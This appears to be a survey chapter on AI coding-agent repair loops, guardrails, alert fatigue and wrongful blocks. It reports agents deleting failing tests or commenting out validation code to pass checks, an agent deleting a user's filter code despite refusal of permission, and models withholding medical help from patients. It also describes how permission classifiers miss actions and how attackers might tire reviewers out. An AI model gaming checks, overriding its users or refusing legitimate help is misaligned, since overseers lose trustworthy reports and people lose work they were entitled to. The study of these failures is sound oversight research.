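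### Repairs that satisfy the check and not its purpose

A loop may also end too soon because the agent has found a way to pass the check without fixing the fault, such as deleting a failing test when that is quicker than repairing the code.

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, looked for such behaviour in everyday use. They collected 16,586 problem reports from the public pages of AI coding tools, filtered them with three language models, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. In 13 of these, which they call "evasive repair", the agent hid an error or a failing test instead of correcting the bug. One agent that had to resolve a mismatch between data types commented out the validation code that raised the error and left notes to finish the job later. It then admitted to "taking shortcuts by commenting out code instead of properly fixing the issues".

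The underlying motive was more common than the 13 cases suggest. Al Hasan and Biswas list "reward exploitation", in which an agent pursues a measurable stand-in for success such as a passing test, as a contributing factor in 122 incidents. More than 65% of all incidents arose during bug fixing or setup. In one, an agent noticed a process using about four processor cores (401% CPU) and responded by starting more servers. In another, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code over an eight-hour debugging session and added 555 lines that did not work.

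In a few cases, a model's safety training led it to "repair" something harmless. In one, a developer was building a filter to keep offensive words out of usernames, which required a list of those words. The agent mistook the list for a violation and deleted the code, even though the developer had refused permission.

Only two of the 547 incidents involved an agent stuck in a loop of failed tool calls, but such loops may not be rare, because people may stop a stuck agent as a nuisance without reporting it. The reports come from users who chose to complain, many of them about Claude Code, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. The study can therefore identify kinds of failure but can't estimate how often they happen.

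A stricter check can increase hidden damage. Agyekum and Santos cite a study by Chen and colleagues in which a security scanner had to approve each round of repair. Latent security degradation, meaning damage the scanner could miss, rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. An agent that optimises for one scanner can degrade what the scanner does not measure. A partial remedy is to hide some tests from the agent and run them only at the end. If the loop sends their results back to the agent, it will optimise for those tests too.

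### When to stop and what to keep

The simplest rule for ending a repair loop is a cap on attempts. Where two or three rounds bring most of the benefit, a cap of three or four loses little. But a fixed cap doesn't depend on whether the agent is making progress. It can stop an agent that is fixing one test per round and has only two tests left, while letting an agent that made no progress in the first round waste the remaining rounds.

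A spending cap reflects the rising cost of each attempt. With the earlier figures, a budget of one million tokens allows 16 attempts, and doubling it adds only nine more. It also covers work that a count of attempts can miss, such as the tool calls that reset Claude Code's count of blocks. The retry budgets that protect servers limit the combined load from all clients, so a single agent can stay well within them while it spends days on a bug it cannot fix.

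Neither cap measures whether the agent is making progress. To check this, the loop can record a fingerprint of the code and the list of failing tests after each round. If a fix for test A breaks test B and the fix for B breaks A again, the same fingerprints soon return. An agent that also changes a comment each time will produce new fingerprints, so it helps to compare the failing tests as well. But an agent may be making real progress on a hard bug while the same tests fail, so a repeated list is better treated as a reason to try another approach than as proof of failure.

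Agyekum and Santos report that checks flipped back and forth in 28.5% of their scenarios, but that regressions occurred in only 13.8%. Every such flip includes a regression, so these figures are hard to reconcile and the true frequency is uncertain. They also found that steps with a regression had far more checks appearing, disappearing or changing status than other steps. A loop could monitor for such a jump with almost no extra work, but they did not test this. *CyberCorrect* (2026) uses similar measures from control engineering. It tracks how often a model's corrections converge, overshoot or oscillate, and includes a judge that decides when to stop and can restore an earlier answer.

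Restoring an earlier version matters because the last one is often not the best. Agyekum and Santos point out that earlier studies of this kind of repair reported the best result reached so far, which cannot fall from one round to the next. A company whose software delivers the final round's output instead of saving the best version also passes any regressions on to users.

Gao and colleagues tested a loop that kept the last version to pass a set of tests and rejected any revision that failed them. Without this protection, the agent ruined 13 of 135 functions that had been correct at the start. With it, the agent ruined none, but it repaired 93 of the 135 functions that started out wrong, down from 100. The protected loop also accepted fewer functions as finished, so correct, accepted results fell slightly, from 219 to 211 of 270. All 13 ruined functions came from three tasks, so chance could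 account for much of the difference. Still, the protection could plausibly prevent some repairs, because some have to break a program temporarily before they can fix it.

A saved version is only as reliable as the tests it passed. Saving also works only for things the software can restore, which include yesterday's code but not an email that has already been sent.

An agent can also submit no repair at all. In *TDAD* (2026), an agent received a map of which tests each change might break. With the map, it submitted no repair in 26% of cases, up from 14%, and solved 29% of the bugs, down from 31%. Whether this is better overall depends on how much damage the missing repairs would have done.

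When the agent has run out of useful attempts, someone else has to take over. GuardianAgentBench, a set of 580 simulated office and customer service tasks, includes a guardrail designed for this (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Guardian Agent Bench*). Before every tool call, the guardrail checks for missing information, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. If any of these three checks fails, the agent receives an explanation and can revise its plan up to twice. If the problem remains, the guardrail permanently blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history and all the feedback given to the agent. Claude Code also turns to a person after a set number of denials.

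With the guardrail, the Claude Opus 4.5 agent completed 30 of the 151 tasks it had failed without it, and failed 2 of the 429 it had completed. This is a good ratio, but the checks may suit this benchmark better than real work, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, generated the tasks, ran the checks and graded most of the results. Each check is a model call, and a tool call that fails twice before its final pass or failure requires nine model calls.

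The limit of two retries keeps the automated part of the loop short and passes the remaining cases to people. They need the history of attempted repairs, because a person who sees only the last error may suggest something the agent has already tried. The more repairs have failed, the longer that history takes to read.

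## Alert floods and approval fatigue

When automation cannot fix a problem, it usually alerts a person. In a company that runs many agents, the same few people may receive alerts from guardrails, monitors and stuck repair loops, as well as requests for approval. Each alert may be reasonable, but people who receive too many stop reading them closely.

### Why most alerts from a good detector are false

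Precision is the share of flagged items that are really harmful. It depends on the share of actions that are harmful (π), the share of those that the detector catches (d) and the false positive rate (f). Out of N actions, the detector flags Nπd harmful ones and N(1 − π)f harmless ones, so:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 5 are harmful, and a guardrail catches 83% of the harmful ones, as Claude Code's classifier did on Anthropic's test set. The guardrail then raises about 4 true alerts a day. The number of false alerts depends on the false positive rate:

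| False positive rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Reading time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 4 | 850 | 0.5% | 43 hours |
| 0.4% | 4 | 40 | 9% | 2.2 hours |
| 0.04% | 4 | 4 | 51% | 24 minutes |

At 8.5%, the company would need more than five people who did nothing else. Three minutes is a guess, but a plausible one. In *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting*, a doctor describes spending two to three minutes on each of 60 to 70 alerts a day, or two to three and a half hours in total.

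Even if the guardrail caught all 5 harmful actions at a 0.4% false positive rate, precision would rise only from 9% to 11%. Better agents would lower precision. If they took half as many harmful actions, there would still be 40 false alerts, and precision would drop to about 5%.

Low precision also rewards carelessness. At 9% precision, a reviewer who dismisses every alert unread is right 91% of the time, and at 0.5% precision, 99.5% of the time.

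### How one fault becomes a flood

An operator who can manage forty alerts spread over a day can't manage forty in five minutes. Engineers who run chemical plants and refineries call this an alarm flood, and people in computing call it an alert flood. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) defines it as a rate higher than the operator can effectively manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

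The guidance sets a much lower target for normal operation, about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. An operator needs that long to assess the situation, act, and see whether the action worked. At that pace, one person can handle 48 alarms in an eight-hour shift, so the 44 daily alerts in the example would nearly fill one reviewer's day, and the 854 would need about 18 reviewers. The three-minute estimate gave a smaller number because it allowed time only for reading, not follow-up. The target is meant for large plants with central control rooms, and the guidance advises other industries to adjust it.

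Correct alerts alone can cause a flood. Suppose 40 services use the same database, and each has three monitors, for errors, slow responses and long queues. If the database fails, all 120 monitors raise an alert. The paging system then sends reminders because nobody has acknowledged the first alerts, and another monitor reports that alerts are arriving late. The engineer needs to know only that the database is down. If 200 agents share a guardrail and it stalls, an alert for each waiting agent could cause a similar flood. The IChemE Safety Centre lists a related fault in plants without a clear alarm policy, where alarms for a cause and its effects appear at a similar priority.

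The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994 happened during such a flood. According to the official report by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, a lightning storm had disturbed the plant about five hours earlier. During the recovery, a valve stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and flammable liquid kept flowing into a vessel that could not empty. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 125 per operator every ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate that now counts as a flood. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people.

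The alarms did not block the valve, so at most they worsened the harm by making the fault harder to find. The investigators also criticised displays that gave no overview of the process, weak training for long disturbances, and the attempt to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down, so fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the explosion.

HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises that every alarm should be useful and relevant, have a defined response, and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. By this standard, many software alerts belong in a log, because nobody can say what the operator should do about them.

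### What hospitals have learned about ignored alerts

Hospitals have the longest record of measuring how people respond to too many alerts. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) counted all 2,558,760 alarms from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

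Nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythm problems and judged 88.8% of them false. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

Nearly a third of alarms concerned problems with the monitoring equipment, such as a loose electrode. Some of these technical alarms matter a great deal, such as the one that sounds when persistent electrical noise in the heart signal makes the monitor stop checking for abnormal rhythms, including lethal ones. A nurse who has learned to ignore technical alarms may leave that patient unprotected. Drew and colleagues also describe a death, widely reported in 2010, that followed several low heart rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

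Drug warnings are more like the prompts an AI agent produces. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact badly, the software shows a warning that the doctor can accept or override. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55% to 96%. An earlier meta-analysis, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), also notes that prescribers override most of the warnings, although the warnings can be useful.

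Many overrides are correct. The share of overrides that researchers judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, and only five of the 44 studies measured what happened to patients. The override rate is therefore a poor measure of how much harm results, though it is good evidence that most warnings change nothing.

A high override rate can hide mistakes even when most overrides are correct. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 warnings about very severe interactions. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases, which suggests that the prescribers were usually right. But the prescribers accepted 79% of those recommendations, so in those cases they agreed that they had missed something. If the 3.2% held for all of the roughly 33,900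 overrides, more than 1,000 would have warranted a pharmacist's advice.

Alert fatigue has two common explanations, which call for different remedies. One is overload, in which people receive more information than they can sort in the time they have. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated alert, even if they receive few alerts in total. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians, who received about 1.3 million reminders to provide recommended care such as vaccines.

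Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient within a year. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over the following months, contrary to what desensitisation would predict.

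These results favour overload as the explanation, and suggest that removing repeats would help more than redesigning old alerts to look new. However, Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which doctors' response rate to a single alert, about recruiting patients for a clinical trial, fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Their own data are also observational, so clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients, and the statistical adjustment for this may have been incomplete.

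### Permission prompts as alerts

A permission prompt interrupts a user's task to get approval for an action that is nearly always harmless. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. Careful users would also approve nearly everything if nearly every action were safe, so the approval rate alone does not prove carelessness. Testing whether users read the prompts requires planting some for dangerous actions.

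Anthropic published such a test in August 2026. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers blocked the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Claude Code's classifier, given the same commands, blocked 937 (89%).

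Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, from which the full breakdown follows:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring both to approve each command would therefore have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943. Reviewers this inattentive add little protection, because the classifier would have blocked most of what they catch anyway.

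The classifier's rate stayed flat through a session, while the testers' fell from about 17% to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than track anyone's attention over time. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between the testers. Anthropic does not say that it chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, and testers who got through 50 prompts before seeing it may have been clicking quickly from the start.

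The testers also worked in a test environment where a mistake could not destroy anything of theirs, and a developer with a real database at stake might read more carefully. Anthropic was evaluating its own product a week before making it the default for many customers, and it does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier blocked in the study. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89%. The finding that people given a long series of prompts missed most of the clearly dangerous ones matters more than the exact percentages.

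Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) looked for a similar decline in ordinary software projects. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code proposed by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience with agents, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. The approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period. The proposed changes had not become smaller, so the paper attributes the trend to habit and a growing workload.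 But size is a rough measure of difficulty, and some reviewers may have learned which agents to trust.

Many people avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands automatically. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. Hospital staff behave similarly. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, found mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies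 of alerts, and in some of them staff had deliberately disabled alarms.

Software that learns from past approvals can turn this habit into policy. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be tired or under pressure to deliver, and may not want the system to start making the same decision automatically.

### How two-stage screening reduces false alerts

Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of actions its classifier has to judge. It exempts read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, because users can inspect and undo those edits with version control. The classifier judges the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

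The second of the classifier's two passes rechecks only what the first one flags. Anthropic measured its effect on three sets of actions:

| Test set | Error measured | After the first pass | After both passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's wishes | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
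| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass therefore removes about 95% of the false alerts and, judging by the 52 real cases, 11% of the true ones. For the company with 10,000 actions a day, that means about 810 fewer false alerts a day and one more harmful action missed every two days.

In this system, both passes read the same text, so the second adds only more reasoning. That may not help if the text lacks a crucial fact, such as who owns a file. But giving the classifier more text can also make it less accurate. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and tool results, the classifier did worse on actions that overstepped the user's wishes. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest of these actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

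These error rates describe an early version. Anthropic later gave the classifier more context about the code and systems it protects, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks from the safety company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier may still be weak when instructions are vague. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites AmPermBench, a benchmark in which automated permission systems missed some actions that went beyond deliberately ambiguous requests.

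Auto mode returns most blocked actions to the agent, so a false alert usually takes none of the user's time, though it can still disrupt the agent's task. A company that instead sends every flagged action to a person has to consider how many that person can read.

### Setting the threshold from the reviewers' capacity

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two guards for the same coding agent. One requests approval five times, and the reviewer considers each request carefully. The other requests approval hundreds of times, and the reviewer approves a malicious action out of habit. The second guard is less safe, so the safest policy is to request approval for only some actions.

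The tester study allows a rough calculation. Suppose one person reviews everything the guardrail flags, and stops 17% of harmful actions when alerts are few but 5% when they are many. With both passes, the reviewer receives 44 alerts a day, about 4.2 of them harmful, and stops 0.7. With only the first pass, the reviewer receives about 854, of which 4.7 are harmful, and stops 0.2. The longer list contains more harmful actions, but the reviewer stops about a third as many. (People would probably pay more attention to a prompt that a guardrail had flagged than the testers paid to ordinary ones, so both results may be too low.)

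A company can also calculate the highest false positive rate its reviewers have time for. If they have two hours a day and each alert takes three minutes, they can read 40 alerts. About 4 will be true, so at most 36 of the 9,995 harmless actions can be flagged, a false positive rate of 0.36%.

This works on an average day but can fail when harmful actions surge. If a faulty update causes 100 harmful actions instead of 5, the guardrail raises about 83 true alerts and 40 false ones, which together take more than six hours to read. A system that discards every alert after the first 40 would lose most of the true ones. It is safer to hold the unreviewed actions, or to pause the agents, until the reviewers catch up.

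Attackers may try to cause a flood of false alerts. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google DeepMind's research on traps for AI agents anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions. Such a flood is therefore a reason to look for an attack as well as to adjust the alert threshold.

### Grouping alerts and removing repeats

Grouping alerts by cause replaces many alerts with one. In the database example, an engineer would receive one message saying that the database is down and 40 services are affected. A few causes often produce a large share of alerts. At the teaching hospital, one pair of blood-thinning drugs triggered 49.8% of the warnings about very severe interactions, so correcting the rule for that pair could almost halve those warnings.

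But grouping alerts can also hide a second fault that begins during the first. Suppose an agent starts copying customer records to an outside server while the database is down. Software that groups alerts only by time will put the copying alert in the same group as the outage alerts. Grouping by known dependencies is safer, because a database failure wouldn't cause an upload to an outside server, but someone has to keep the record of dependencies up to date.

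Deduplication removes repeats of the same alert. Repeats are an obvious target given the findings of Ancker and colleagues, and some add very little information. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* studied warnings about common painkillers based on patients' genes. Each additional warning was more likely to be overridden, perhaps because the patient was already taking the drug without trouble. The paper suggests letting doctors snooze a warning for about a year.

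A repeat may look the same even when the circumstances have changed. The patient may now take a higher dose, or a command that was safe in a test folder may now run on live data. Deduplication should therefore compare the target and the amount as well as the type of action, and old decisions should expire. Similarly, operators in process plants can "shelve" a nuisance alarm, but engineering controls such as a time limit bring it back.

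### Asking fewer and more important questions

Asking users to approve whole plans instead of single commands also reduces the number of prompts. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are asked to approve but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people think about plans, although they may reject many because they prefer a different design rather than because they have spotted a danger. The agent may also depart from an approved plan, so a guardrail still has to check individual actions.

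Companies can reserve human approval for actions that are hard to undo. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, proposes letting low-risk actions proceed automatically, requiring approval for risky ones, and prohibiting some actions entirely. It also suggests checkpoints that let developers undo an agent's work, which would make many approvals unnecessary. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar division in OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent. Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks.

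*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how engineers at two of Anthropic's customers limit automatic approval. One, at the health technology company Garner Health, lets the classifier judge most actions but has configured it not to approve messages to other people. The other, at the software company Gusto, checks every tool call by hand when working on live infrastructure. Both reserve their attention for mistakes that would be hard to undo, but these are a vendor's success stories and give no error rates.

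With fewer approvals, each one covers more, so a mistake can do more harm. Wrongly approving a plan may authorise a hundred commands, rather than a single command that deletes a file. Actions can also be put in the wrong category. An edit to a file inside the project is normally easy to undo, but if that file controls a website that updates automatically, the change may reach customers within minutes.

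### When suppression hides a real alarm

Every method of reducing alerts will sometimes remove a true one, and a rare alarm may be the main reason for having the monitor. *Reduction of false alarms in the intensive care unit* cites an algorithm that suppressed 59.7% of false heart alarms. It suppressed no true alarms of most kinds, but it removed 9.4% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, which can kill. A hospital could reasonably decide not to use the algorithm for ventricular tachycardia alarms but to use it for the others.

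The harm from suppressing a true alarm depends on whether staff would have responded to it. Suppose staff respond to a share a of true alarms before suppression. Suppression then removes a share s of the true alarms, and staff respond to a larger share b of those that remain. They respond to more true alarms than before if b(1 − s) is greater than a. When s is 9.4%, their response rate has to rise by just over a tenth of its old value, for example from 50% to a little over 55%. For the classifier's second pass, which removes 11% of true alerts, it has to rise by about an eighth.

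The testers' decline from 17% to 5% suggests that attention can vary by much more than this, but it doesn't show that tired people become attentive again once the false alerts stop. Ancker and colleagues cite research in which override rates fell after a hospital discontinued irrelevant alerts. Some of that drop would occur even if nobody read the remaining alerts more carefully, because removing the alerts that people override most lowers the average. A better test would plant known dangerous items before and after the change and count how many of them people catch.

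Some alarms should never be suppressed, even when the calculation favors it. In Claude Code, for example, the auto mode classifier is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

For everything else, a company can log the alerts it suppresses and read a sample, but a random sample will turn up very little. In the example, the second pass removes about 810 alerts a day, including one true alert every two days. Someone who spent two hours a day reading 40 of them at random would find a true one about every 39 days. They should find more in the same time by first reading the suppressed alerts about deletions, payments and outside uploads, because missed actions of those kinds are the most likely to do lasting damage. A small random sample is still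 useful for finding harm that nobody thought to look for.

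## Wrongful blocks and how they spread through an agent's task

A wrongful block or refusal can do harm, although designers often treat blocking as the safe choice when a check is inconclusive, because it creates no work for a reviewer. It can withhold help that someone needs within days. It can also stop an agent halfway through a job. For example, if a guardrail blocks an agent that has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database, neither database is complete. People who run into too many blocks may also switch to a tool with fewer protections or turn the protections off.

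Incident reports probably undercount wrongful blocks. Al Hasan and Biswas attributed only 2.7% of their coding-tool incidents to over-triggered guardrails, but someone who gives up and does the job by hand has little reason to file a report.

### What models withhold from patients

IatroBench measures this kind of harm directly. Gringras, a physician, wrote 60 clinical scenarios and gave each one to six models ten times, for a total of 3,600 responses. Forty-four of the scenarios form 22 pairs, in which a patient asks for help in one version and a doctor asks about a similar case in the other. Graders scored each response from 0 to 3 for dangerous advice and from 0 to 4 for omission harm. On the omission scale, 0 means the response gives the user a workable way forward and 4 means the model refuses to engage.

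In the sedative case, the patient's psychiatrist has retired, the next appointment is six weeks away, and the family doctor will not prescribe the drug. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a tapering schedule in all five graded responses. It did warn that stopping suddenly was dangerous and suggested places to get a temporary prescription. When a psychiatrist asked, it gave a schedule all five times and added that ten days was too short for a safe taper. The benchmark's reference answer also describes a ten-day schedule as an emergency stopgap, so a cautious doctor might defend part of the refusal.

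Gringras subtracted the omission score for the doctor's version from that for the patient's version. The average gap across five models was +0.38 when Claude Opus 4.6 graded the responses and +0.22 when Gemini 3 Flash graded a different sample. Both gaps are less than a tenth of the four-point scale but unlikely to be due to chance.

A checklist gives more specific evidence. For each scenario, Gringras listed six to eight things a good answer should do and marked in advance which were likely to conflict with a model's safety training. On those safety-sensitive items, models scored 82.0% for doctors and 68.9% for patients, a drop of 13.1 points, compared with a drop of 1.7 points on the other items. A grader who just preferred the doctors' versions would have produced similar drops on both kinds of item. However, the checklist results come from only eight pairs, and Claude Opus 4.6 did all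 the grading. With the pairs as the unit of analysis, the difference between the two drops is not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

The graders disagreed sharply about which models withhold information. Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own responses the largest gap, +0.65, while Gemini 3 Flash put that gap at +0.06 and found most of the effect in Llama 4, at +0.83. Llama 4 also did badly with doctors, so it may lack the knowledge rather than withhold it. The disagreement is partly about what counts as help. Gemini's instructions capped the omission score at 1 for any response that offered one concrete way forward, such as sending the patient to an emergency department. Gemini gave a zero to 87% of the responses in which Claude found an omission. Two physicians who used Gemini's instructions agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other.

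The study has other limits:

- The paired versions differ in wording, in the type of request and in at least one clinical detail, so the gap can't be put down to the user's identity alone.
- Gringras chose scenarios that set safety training against medical need, and kept only those that triggered cautious behaviour in at least four models during pilot tests. The results therefore do not show how often models withhold help in ordinary conversations.
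- Most of Claude's 785 grades were for responses from a pilot run, which the registered plan had said the analysis would not use.
- Gringras predicted that models with more safety training would have larger gaps and found almost no correlation (0.10). Five models are too few to rule a link out.

Gringras left the sixth model, GPT-5.2, out of the average because it returned no text for 73 of 220 doctors' prompts, though it answered all 220 patients' prompts. Nearly all the blank responses had used the full length allowance, so the model may have run out of room before writing anything, or a filter may have removed the text. A benchmark that scores only dangerous statements would rate a blank response as perfectly safe.

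### A near-absolute block in two hospitals

IatroBench grades text, so it cannot show what happens to patients. A randomised trial published in 2010 by Brian Strom and colleagues followed patients, though it tested a fixed rule rather than an AI. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the design. Patients who take the blood thinner warfarin with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, are much more likely to bleed. At two Philadelphia hospitals, pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both. The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians either to that practice or to software that blocked the second order.

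Penn Medicine calls the new warning a "nearly hard stop" because it was deliberately inconvenient to get past. Clinicians had to phone the pharmacy or state that the antibiotic was to prevent one particular kind of pneumonia.

The block changed behaviour far more than the phone calls did. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of 194 cases, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the phone-call group. But the researchers checked monthly for unintended effects and found four patients whose treatment had suffered. One received the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive measure. The other two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

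The researchers found no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused. The hospital's ethics board still ended the trial early, after about six months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to withhold the new warning from the comparison group.

The four patients were 8% of the 52 whose orders triggered the block, though with so few cases the true rate could be much lower or higher. Strom and Schinnar say it is unclear whether the block did more harm than good, because nobody had counted the bleeds it prevented. The trial's measure of success also could not distinguish a clinician who avoided a dangerous combination from one who gave up on a drug the patient needed. Judging a guardrail for AI agents by how many actions it stops has the same problem.

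### A false match that became a ban

The damage from a false positive depends on what the system does next. Discord, a chat service, compares uploaded images with known harmful material. Its system reportedly flagged harmless grids, including chessboards and spreadsheets, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026).

Discord expected some false matches, so its system was supposed to pause the user's uploads until an employee had reviewed the image, according to a company statement quoted in Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* (2026). A bug banned the account instead, and GMX (2026) reported that the same bug kept the ban in place even after staff had cleared the account. The bans affected about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 and another 200 over one weekend in July. Discord says it has restored them all, but a note that users attached to its statement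 disputes this.

The human reviewers apparently did their job, but their decisions had no effect. A company that relies on review to correct its guardrail therefore needs to test that a successful appeal restores what the user lost.

### How small error rates add up

An agent faces far more checks than a Discord user does. If a guardrail wrongly blocks a share f of harmless actions, each action gets through with probability 1 − f. If the errors are independent, all n actions in a task get through with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one wrongful block is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' tool calls, a task with 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of meeting one:

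| False positive rate | 10 checked actions | 50 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04% | 0.4% | 2% | 8% | 33% |
| 0.4% | 4% | 18% | 55% | 98% |
| 2% | 18% | 64% | 98% | Almost 100% |

Adding guardrails raises the chance of a wrongful block, just as adding actions does. If three guardrails each check all 200 actions in a task, and each wrongly blocks 0.4% of them independently of the others, the chance of at least one wrongful block rises to 91%.

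Real errors tend to cluster, so they affect fewer tasks than independent errors would. At a wrongful-block rate of 0.4%, a hundred tasks of 200 actions each would produce about 80 wrongful blocks. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 55 of the tasks, most of them only once. If the blocks came in runs of eight, they would affect only about ten tasks, but would probably do more damage to each.

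Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto had at least one block. This figure includes correct blocks, and Anthropic doesn't say how long the sessions were, so it is not a test of the formula.

A wrongful block does not always ruin a task, because the agent can often find another way. In the trial by Naik and colleagues, the guardrail very rarely made the agent fail a task it could otherwise complete.

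### How one refusal leads to more

A refusal cascade is a chain in which one block or refusal causes further failures, blocks or refusals. It can begin when the next program does not recognise a block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a safeguard blocks a request from a developer's program to the model, the program by default receives a stop reason and status code 200, the web's standard signal for success. A program that checks only the status code may pass along an empty answer as if it were complete.

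Suppose a company has one agent that reads reports of new software flaws, a second that picks out the flaws affecting the company, and a coordinator that assigns the work. A safeguard misclassifies a report as attack planning and blocks the first agent's request, so the second agent receives nothing.

If the second agent treats the empty answer as an error, it asks again. The first agent sends the same report, and the filter blocks it again. After three attempts the coordinator changes the plan, perhaps by giving the report to a different agent, but that agent uses the same model and is blocked too. With three plans of three attempts each, one wrongful block becomes nine. If the second agent instead takes the empty answer to mean that there were no flaws, it reports that the company is safe. This is probably worse, because retries leave a trail of errors that someone could notice.

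Blocks can also spread through a conversation. Anthropic says that the checks on Fable 5 cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. A passage that triggers a block can therefore trigger another on the next turn, even if the user has changed the subject.

Mike Loukides, who prepares a monthly list of technology trends for the publisher O'Reilly, had this problem with another Claude model, Sonnet 5. For a couple of months he had used saved instructions to have Claude collect the day's technology news. One day a cybersecurity safeguard blocked the task. Claude suggested that the cause was a description of one news site, which mentioned "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting". Loukides rewrote the description, but every further request in the original session produced the same error, including a request to save the corrected file. The corrected instructions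 worked in a new session. The original ones had also worked with a smaller Claude model, and a similar set worked with one of OpenAI's models.

This is one user's account, and it doesn't show how common such chains are. The explanation came from the model itself, although the successful repair supports it. Anthropic's 0.4% figure is for single tool calls and IatroBench scores single answers, so neither measures how far a block spreads. A direct test would insert one false block at a random step in tasks that an agent can otherwise complete, then count the extra calls, further blocks and failed tasks that follow.

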